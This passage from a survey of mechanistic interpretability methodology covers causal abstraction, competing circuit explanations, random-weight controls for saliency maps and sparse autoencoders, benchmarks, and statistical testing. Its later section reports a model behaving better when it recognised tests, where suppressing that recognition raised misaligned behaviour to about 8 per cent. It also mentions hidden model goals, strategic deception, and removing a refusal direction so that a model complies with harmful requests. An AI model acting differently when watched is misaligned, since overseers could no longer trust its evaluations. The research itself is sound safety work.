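The algorithm-first search is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables such that intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. The theory allows nonlinear maps, but researchers usually restrict themselves to linear ones, which means they look for each variable along directions in activation space.

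Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the theory says almost nothing: any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values real inputs can produce, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
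- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the theorem holds. Every input produces different activations, so a complex enough map can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set the activations to a pattern that yields that answer. The map then does the computing, while the network only encodes the input and turns the final pattern into an output.

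Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether researchers could find in practice the kind that their theorem proves to exist. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, and the indirect object task. Their candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions in untrained models with random weights. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

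Flexible maps also removed evidence about where in the network the variables are. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find early on. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Testing the map on new material may be a better safeguard, since the flexible map failed when the names in the test set were not in the training set. A researcher who reports an alignment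 can easily run that test, and should also give a reason to expect the variable to be linear.

### Different circuits in one language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections between components. Their search method learns an on-off switch for each connection. It rewards circuits that are small and accurate, and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They tested every circuit with all other connections set to zero.

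On the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that both chose the right name every time. One has 1,158 connections and the other has 1,289. They share 96, which is 4.1 per cent of the connections that appear in at least one of the circuits. On the other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, with accuracies between 91 and 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many.

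The paper describes the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, half as many as the circuits did. The difference from chance is much clearer across 20 searches, whose circuits had 11 connections in common. Random sets of that size would almost certainly have none. Those 11 connections alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy, and a subset of just three achieved 86.7 per cent. The searches therefore converged on a few shared connections, even though most of each circuit varied.

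Chen and colleagues tested whether the model needs these three connections, which form a chain from the input through the first block of neurons and one late attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because removing one already breaks the chain. When they excluded all three from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the whole task, but they could find good circuits for each of the two name orders separately. So whether the three connections are indispensable depends on whether the name orders count as one task or two.

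Some of the variety comes from lenient scoring. With another search method, the two least similar indirect object circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the search scored circuits on getting the right answer, but by 34 per cent when it scored them on matching the model's full output distribution. The margin in the three-head example has a similar effect, because a stricter comparison rules out some circuits that get the answer right.

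Chen and colleagues also prove that low-overlap circuits can exist. Their argument treats the model's output as a sum of contributions from its connections. So many subsets of connections are possible that some will have almost the same sum, and if the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference will not change the model's answer. The proof leaves out the model's normalisation steps and assumes that contributions add up approximately linearly on the task's prompts. It shows that we should expect alternative circuits under these conditions, but not that the intact model uses more than one of them.

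Mamba-2 is a language model that carries a compressed memory through the text instead of attending to earlier words as a transformer does. A gate in each of its heads controls how strongly each new item changes the memory. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied heads whose gates open unusually wide at boundaries, such as the start of a text. They selected one set of heads that respond specifically to the start and another with the highest activations overall. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads.

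Ablating the first set raised the model's loss on the words after the start by 1.70 nats more than ablating random sets of the same size, and ablating the second raised it by 2.40 nats more. (An increase of one nat means the typical probability of the correct next word falls by a factor of about 2.7.) The 13 shared heads might have caused both effects, so Jiang and Zhang also ablated the heads unique to each set, in two models and for two kinds of prediction. In all four cases, the heads unique to at least one set still had a clear effect, but this was true of both sets in only one case.

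This shows that one selection method can miss heads that matter. It is weaker evidence of rival mechanisms, because ablation measures necessity, and two sets of heads can both be necessary if they do different parts of the same job. Chen and colleagues tested for alternatives more directly by checking whether each circuit could do the task alone. Jiang and Zhang's selection method did track the causal effect well in the older Mamba-1, whose gates control single channels instead of whole heads.

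The choice of search method can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani, whose circuits of heads and neuron blocks were barely specific to their tasks, also compared their two extraction methods. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent on average, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. Yet within a task, both methods chose largely the same components from prompt to prompt. At their main settings, the task's circuit covered a median of 89 per cent of a single prompt's circuit with one method and 78 per cent with the other. Stability under one method therefore doesn't guarantee that another would find the same circuit.

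### One mechanism behind many circuits

Circuits that look different may also be different samples of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Jingcheng Niu, with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this with a copying task. The prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again, and the model must produce the sixth. The team could vary the input by using common or rare words without changing the task.

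One study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three fresh samples per model from each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6 per cent on average, and circuits from the same band by only 38.5 per cent. Most of the variation therefore comes from repeating the extraction, and word frequency adds little, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

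Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared in every condition and added those found in only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own. Connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The team could also swap internal activations between bands, which suggests that the model represents the words in the same way across bands.

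A negative result like this could mean the tests were too weak, so the team built a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised word after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The same pipeline detected this difference. On the copying task, the pipeline could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but it did not test for specialisation at particular word positions or in features within a component.

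In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

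Coarse tests can hide differences between circuits. When a search selects one connection from an attention head, many evaluations keep all of that head's outgoing connections. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Circuits with different connections may then look equally good because the test restores the connections they lack.

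The title's "one mechanism" still goes slightly beyond the transfer results. A circuit that copied words in an entirely different way would also work on both rare and common words, so successful transfer shows that two circuits do the same job, but not that they do it the same way. The shared connections and interchangeable activations are better evidence for a common mechanism, and they fit the 11 connections that survived all of Chen and colleagues' searches. Together, the two papers support a mechanism with a stable core and many interchangeable additions more strongly than many separate mechanisms. Neither shows how much each addition contributes when the whole model runs.

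### Two accounts of how networks learn group operations

Sometimes two explanations compete because researchers have described the same structure in different terms. This happened with small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to doing a single one, which the network has to predict.

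In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. For five objects, one can use a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones. A 1 in column 1, row 3 means that the rearrangement moves the object in position 1 to position 3. If ρ(a) is the matrix for rearrangement a, then doing b and then a has the matrix ρ(a)ρ(b). In their account, the network scores each candidate answer c as

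score(c) = trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. With these grids, the score counts how many of the five objects c sends to the right place. Only the correct answer scores 5.

Much of the evidence looked strong in one network trained on the 120 rearrangements. The representations accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variance in the weights that encode the inputs. Removing the terms for the product matrix from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to about 21, while keeping only those terms preserved the network's performance. The evidence was weaker at the output, where the predicted scores explained 59 per cent of the variance, compared with 95 to 99 per cent for cyclic groups, which work like addition on a clock face.

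In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group divides into. With five objects, for example, the 24 rearrangements that move the object in position 1 to position 3 form a coset. If b is in that coset and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 2, then applying b and then a moves the object in position 1 to position 2. This narrows the answer from 120 candidates to 24, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one. The network can find the answer this way without multiplying matrices.

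The grids show how closely the two accounts are related. Column 1 of a rearrangement's matrix records where the object in position 1 goes, which is the same as recording which of these blocks the rearrangement belongs to. When one multiplies the matrices, the entry in column 1, row 2 is

ρ(a)₂₁ρ(b)₁₁ + ρ(a)₂₂ρ(b)₂₁ + ρ(a)₂₃ρ(b)₃₁ + ρ(a)₂₄ρ(b)₄₁ + ρ(a)₂₅ρ(b)₅₁

where the first small number gives the row and the second the column. The third term is the coset rule just described: it equals 1 when b moves position 1 to position 3 and a moves position 3 to position 2. Matrix multiplication is therefore a collection of such rules.

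Wilson Wu and colleagues reconciled the accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025). They found that each neuron reads a representation along particular vectors, and that the group's matrices permute a finite set of these vectors. If some of the operations leave a vector unchanged, a neuron that reads along it gives the same value for every element of a coset. Chughtai and colleagues were right that the weights are built from representations, and Stander and colleagues were right about what individual neurons respond to. But the hidden layer does not carry out the full matrix multiplication as a separate step, and coset membership alone does not explain how the neurons' readings combine into an output.

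Wu's team also used a more demanding test than ablation. They turned their explanation into a mathematical proof that a given network's accuracy is at least a certain value. A proof based on an explanation with an important gap cannot guarantee a useful minimum accuracy, and the team could not prove a useful minimum from either earlier explanation alone.

Both earlier papers had passed peer review. Lan and colleagues say the two papers could not be compared because their methods differed, and they use the case to argue for continuous reviewing after publication. Each team's experiments supported its own description, but neither team's experiments were enough to show how the two descriptions fit together.

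### What an author can still claim

Authors who cannot show that a circuit is the only one that performs a task can still claim that it is sufficient, if they specify the ablation, the search method and the kind of component. For example, "The model produces the right name when all connections except these 1,158 are set to zero" remains true no matter how many other circuits do the same.

Authors can also report what the alternatives have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. These shared connections need to be tested separately, because the threshold for keeping them matters. In their study, the connections present in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. For circuits found by looking at activations, Jiang and Zhang suggest selecting components again by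 a different criterion, then ablating the components that appear in only one of the two selections. This takes two extra runs. If ablating the components found only by the second selection has an effect, the first selection was incomplete.

How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it predicts or controls behaviour, even if others would do so equally well. A researcher who wants to make a model refuse more often may need only one intervention that works. Claims that a model cannot do something are harder to support. If several circuits can produce a dangerous behaviour, disabling one may change nothing, just as ablating one head changes nothing in the three-head model. An author who claims to have removed the behaviour therefore has to show that no other mechanism produces it.

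## Controls, statistics and tests against simple baselines

An interpretability method can give convincing results even where there is nothing to find. Researchers can check for this by applying the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the random network's results look as good as the trained network's, the method has not given evidence of anything the trained network learned.

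### Saliency maps and the random-weights control

This control became prominent through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can explain a network only if it depends on the network's weights. They gave the example of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs. A gradient-based explanation of this model is the pair (w₁, w₂), which measures the model's sensitivity to each input, so changing the weights changes the explanation.

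"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either in a single layer or in successive layers until none of the original weights remained. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that barely changed when the upper layers were random. These maps largely trace the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

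A method can also fail this check because of the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, a map that reflects the network and one that does not may both highlight that object, and a control of this kind is informative only if right and wrong explanations would look different. The study therefore put several objects in each image and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain version both passed on tasks like these, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

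### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by indirect measures, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations. Another measure is an automated interpretability score. For this score, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The score is higher when the predictions are more accurate.

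Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random ones. One was the same model before training. For the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the embeddings. Embeddings are the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word). As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

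In many settings, SAEs scored about as well on the random transformers as on the trained ones, while scores on the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest model than in the larger ones. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

The features suggest why the scores are so similar. One feature, from layer 20 of a randomised model, responds to the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. It was automatically described as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority. Random weights do not erase the identity of a token, so an SAE can still find features that respond to one token, and their activity is usually easy to predict.

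To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, while in random models features stayed specific to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions, and the average score did not show this effect of training.

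Interpretability researchers responded quickly to the paper, which first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one contributor blamed the evaluation methods and would have bet that features from random networks were much worse. Another pointed out that the random-network features they had seen in the paper's appendix all responded to single tokens. Contributors also quoted Anthropic's first SAE study, from 2023, which included a similar control on a one-layer model. The researchers found many single-token features in that control and could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

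These replies defend SAEs more than they dispute the experiment. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs capture only what a random transformer contains, and their new title attributes the problem to the metrics. They also cite an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

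A second control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with one of these parts constrained:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change.
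- The frozen encoder has random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The team compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance measures reconstruction, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for a perfect copy. The probing score is how accurately a classifier recognises a concept from the single most relevant feature. The editing score measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

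| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

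The paper's own statistics weaken the claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. With three training runs per condition, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons do not establish equality, because three runs can easily miss a real difference. The best probing and editing scores in the table also come from different baselines.

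The editing score is easy to misread because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and such an edit gets no credit for the first and full credit for the second. One frozen SAE on Llama, which reconstructed nothing and probed at chance, scored 0.485 on editing. Measured from 0.5, which is also chance level in probing, the frozen decoder in the table keeps about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage in editing and 87 per cent in probing. Random directions are therefore a strong baseline in probing, where one can choose the best of 73,728 features, but a much weaker one in editing.

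The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE in editing, where none of its six comparisons was significant. But it is less random than its name suggests. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a perpendicular direction it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but a partial alignment could still be useful. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows much less learning, the editing score fell only to 0.681. This supports their argument, though some learned alignment is still possible.

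They also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, each with a known direction. They counted a feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, a BatchTopK SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 297 features, or 9 per cent. A second type of SAE recovered 7 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, each SAE recovered three features.

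The February 2026 preprint presented the 9 per cent as a result about SAEs in general. A later version limits the finding to three of the four types tested, because the fourth, TopK, did much better. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. The synthetic features also occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real networks. The experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well with a largely wrong set of features, so good reconstruction does not prove that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

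They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several random seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also tests stability against a baseline, by comparing the similarity between directions learned in different training runs with the similarity expected between random directions. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs stayed within 1.5 per cent of the random level.

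Baselines do not help if the metric is unreliable. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. It checks how much scores vary between repeated evaluations of the same SAE, whether they track the ground truth on synthetic data, and whether they distinguish earlier from later stages of training. Two metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. Korznikov and colleagues used neither metric.

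### Networks built to contain a known circuit

Random controls can expose a method that finds structure everywhere, but testing whether a method finds the *right* structure requires networks whose mechanisms are already known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose. It starts with programs that a compiler called Tracr can turn into transformer circuits, then trains networks to implement those circuits. The training is designed so that intervening on a component in the circuit has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the program, while components outside the circuit have no effect. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network than the weights Tracr produces.

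When a circuit is already known, researchers can count the connections a search method correctly includes and those it wrongly adds. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that matter little. On this benchmark, it was substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network to keep. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients and needs much less computation.

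Each of these networks is very small and runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model handles many tasks at once. The developers argue that a method that fails on these networks will also fail on large models. Success is less informative, because a method can excel on artificial data and then lose its lead on real activations, as TopK SAEs did.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mostly used real language models instead. The four tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a fifth that the team trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task. The benchmark fixes the prompts and their altered counterparts, and keeps a test set private so that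 researchers cannot tune their methods to it.

One track compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is a logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, which avoids judging a method by one arbitrary cut-off. They then summarise the curve in two ways. The first score is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model.

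The two scores can rank methods differently. Suppose that one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size and another's have 0.9. The first method scores higher on performance, but the second resembles the model more closely, with a distance of 0.1 instead of 0.2. A researcher looking for components that help with a task would prefer the first method, while one who wants to explain how the model works, including the components that hinder the task, would prefer the second.

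The other track uses interchange interventions to score how well a method matches features to causal variables, which are the intermediate quantities in a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. The trained directions of distributed alignment search did best at finding causal variables, while SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. Distributed alignment search has an advantage over SAEs in this comparison because researchers specify which variable it should find, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. The ordinary dimensions require no training, so they are a more informative baseline for SAEs.

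Mueller and colleagues' benchmark makes results comparable, and they interpret the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress. However, the true circuit is known in only one of the five models, so researchers can check whether a method selected the right connections only in that model. In the four ordinary models, a high score means that a method finds circuits that are faithful under the benchmark's chosen ablation, and faithfulness is sensitive to that choice.

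### Published circuits as an answer key

Some researchers now use language models as interpretability agents, which design experiments and explain components on their own. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human experts on six published circuit analyses. They warn against treating the published explanations as ground truth.

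Researchers gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits that people had already analyzed, and had it explain what each component did. The agent could patch activations, inspect attention patterns and read intermediate states, and it used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the roles described in the circuit's original paper. The agent appeared competitive with the human analyses, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass.

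Some disagreements with the experts cast doubt on the published explanations. One paper had classified a head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one. Haklay and colleagues examined 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The head might still behave as described on the original task's prompts, but the label is too broad without that condition. An agent scored against the published label would lose marks for describing the head more accurately.

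Agreement with published findings can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial cues. An agent that has memorised that GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads can report them without discovering them. The matching step also allows agreement by chance, since the papers describe only two to seven roles per circuit. Choosing a role at random would be right about half the time when there are two and one time in seven when there are seven.

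Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a known correct explanation. If an explanation gives two components the same role, they should be interchangeable. They present this test as a first step that does not solve all the problems they found. Another safeguard would be to test agents on newly built networks with known circuits, because these networks cannot have appeared in the agents' training data.

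### Random component sets and repeated comparisons

Suppose that ablating a ten-head circuit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points. A researcher needs to know how much ablating ten random heads would lower it, so they can ablate 999 random sets of ten heads for comparison. If four of those sets lower accuracy at least as much as the circuit does, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. This is the probability that the circuit would rank in the top five of the 1,000 sets if it were also a random set.

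The number of random sets limits how small this p-value can be. The truthfulness-editing study used 16 random draws, so ranking its result against them could not give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06. The tiny value it reported therefore depends on an assumption about how the random results are distributed.

A random baseline with as many components as the circuit may still be too weak. If all the circuit's heads are in late layers, where heads can affect the output directly, random sets from the whole network are too easy to beat. A fairer baseline uses random heads from the same layers, or with similar activation sizes. Circuits for other tasks are an even harder baseline, which Li and Subramani's circuits barely beat.

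Searching many components also risks false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affected a task, testing each at the usual 5 per cent threshold would flag about seven. Joshi and colleagues compare this risk to a well-known case in neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads that gives 0.00035, which requires almost 2,900 random draws per head. Selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing only those heads on another often takes less computation.

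### Confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for circuits

A confidence interval shows how much a score could change with a different sample of prompts. Suppose one method's circuit matches the model's answer on 87 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and another's matches it on 84 per cent of a separate 1,000. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, so the data do not quite rule out that the methods are equally good. Testing both circuits on the same prompts would often narrow the interval, because some prompts are hard for both.

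A confidence interval calculated over prompts reflects only the variation between prompts, not the variation from rerunning the search, retraining an SAE or choosing another ablation. A paper can therefore report a very precise score for a circuit that would look different if the researchers extracted it again.

Hypothesis tests can make claims about a circuit falsifiable. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests for three properties: that the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had written into the model, had all three properties, while the circuits discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees.

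A non-significant result can mean success or failure, depending on the null hypothesis, the statement that a test tries to reject. If the null hypothesis is that the circuit performs exactly as well as the model, a circuit can pass because the researcher used too few prompts to detect a difference. With enough prompts, almost any circuit will fail, because some tiny difference nearly always exists. Researchers can instead decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say three percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that margin. Using more prompts then makes it easier to distinguish circuits within the margin from those outside it.

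### Certified evaluation

Ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, researchers look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. With a 5 per cent threshold, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive to about 19 per cent. Researchers also search for inputs on which an explanation might fail, so their samples no longer represent the distribution they want to describe.

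*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, addresses both problems. It first defines the quantity being estimated as the average of a bounded score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. It then calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid no matter how often researchers check them or when they decide to stop.

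Weighting lets the researcher concentrate on suspected failures without distorting the average. Suppose a kind of intervention suspected of failing makes up 10 per cent of the stated distribution but half of the researcher's samples. Each result from that kind is weighted by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and every other result by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the researcher still draws some samples from the stated distribution, no single weight can become too large.

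The basic version of the method assumes only that scores lie within a fixed range, so its intervals are wide. A second version takes advantage of scores that vary little, and needed 10 to 30 times less testing to certify a claim in Asiaee's experiments. The experiments covered networks that classify handwritten digits and circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They certified some claims of high fidelity, but also showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The results depended on the distribution of interventions, and a single reported percentage would have hidden this dependence.

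A certificate applies only to the stated quantity. If a patch works through a dormant pathway, more samples will make the estimate of the patch's effect more precise, but they won't show that the model normally uses that pathway. Researchers also can't use the certificate to decide which interventions to include.

### Usefulness as evidence

Some researchers think the field should judge its methods less by measures of explanation quality and more by whether they solve practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should test their work on proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers cannot test directly, such as making future AI systems safe.

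The team bases this partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell what a smaller error would allow them to do. They learned more from concrete tasks. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. SAEs did help to uncover unexpected things, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team decided to give SAEs lower priority, and doubts it could have made that decision confidently from reconstruction scores.

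Google DeepMind advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to introduce complex ones only when those fail. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

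This view still allows for explanation, because a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from a mechanistic claim, for instance that removing a refusal direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. The post also warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

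Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only under further assumptions. The same success may have several internal explanations, and the proxy justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out those that would fail on the real goal. They argue that the SAE classifiers' failure on unfamiliar data was predictable because the training data had not determined which features should carry over.

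Reconstruction error alone cannot identify a unique set of features. If an autoencoder mixes its features in a reversible way and its decoder undoes the mixing, the error stays exactly the same. Requiring sparsity excludes many such mixtures, but not necessarily all of them. To justify a single set of features, researchers need further conditions, such as data in which the underlying concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together, reconstruction accuracy cannot show which feature represents which.

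Both sides distrust reconstruction scores, and the DeepMind team already recommends testing on different data. The two sides disagree about how to handle cases that nobody can test yet. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which a result should transfer, so that others can check them before relying on it. The DeepMind team prefers to keep improving the proxies and learn from failures. Neither approach can guarantee that a method will work on a future model, since a stated assumption may turn out to be false for that model.

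Usefulness can be hard to establish without causal evidence. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the DeepMind team says a core difficulty is verifying that the change in behaviour comes from suppressing test awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention. One control is to steer the model along random directions with the same strength. If misaligned behaviour rises just as much, the result provides little evidence about test awareness, however useful the intervention seemed.

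## Null results and findings that a computation is distributed

Controls and baseline comparisons often produce null results, where the expected effect, component or advantage does not appear. A null result alone does not show that the component does nothing, or that the network spreads the computation over many parts.

### No effect found, a negligible effect and a distributed computation

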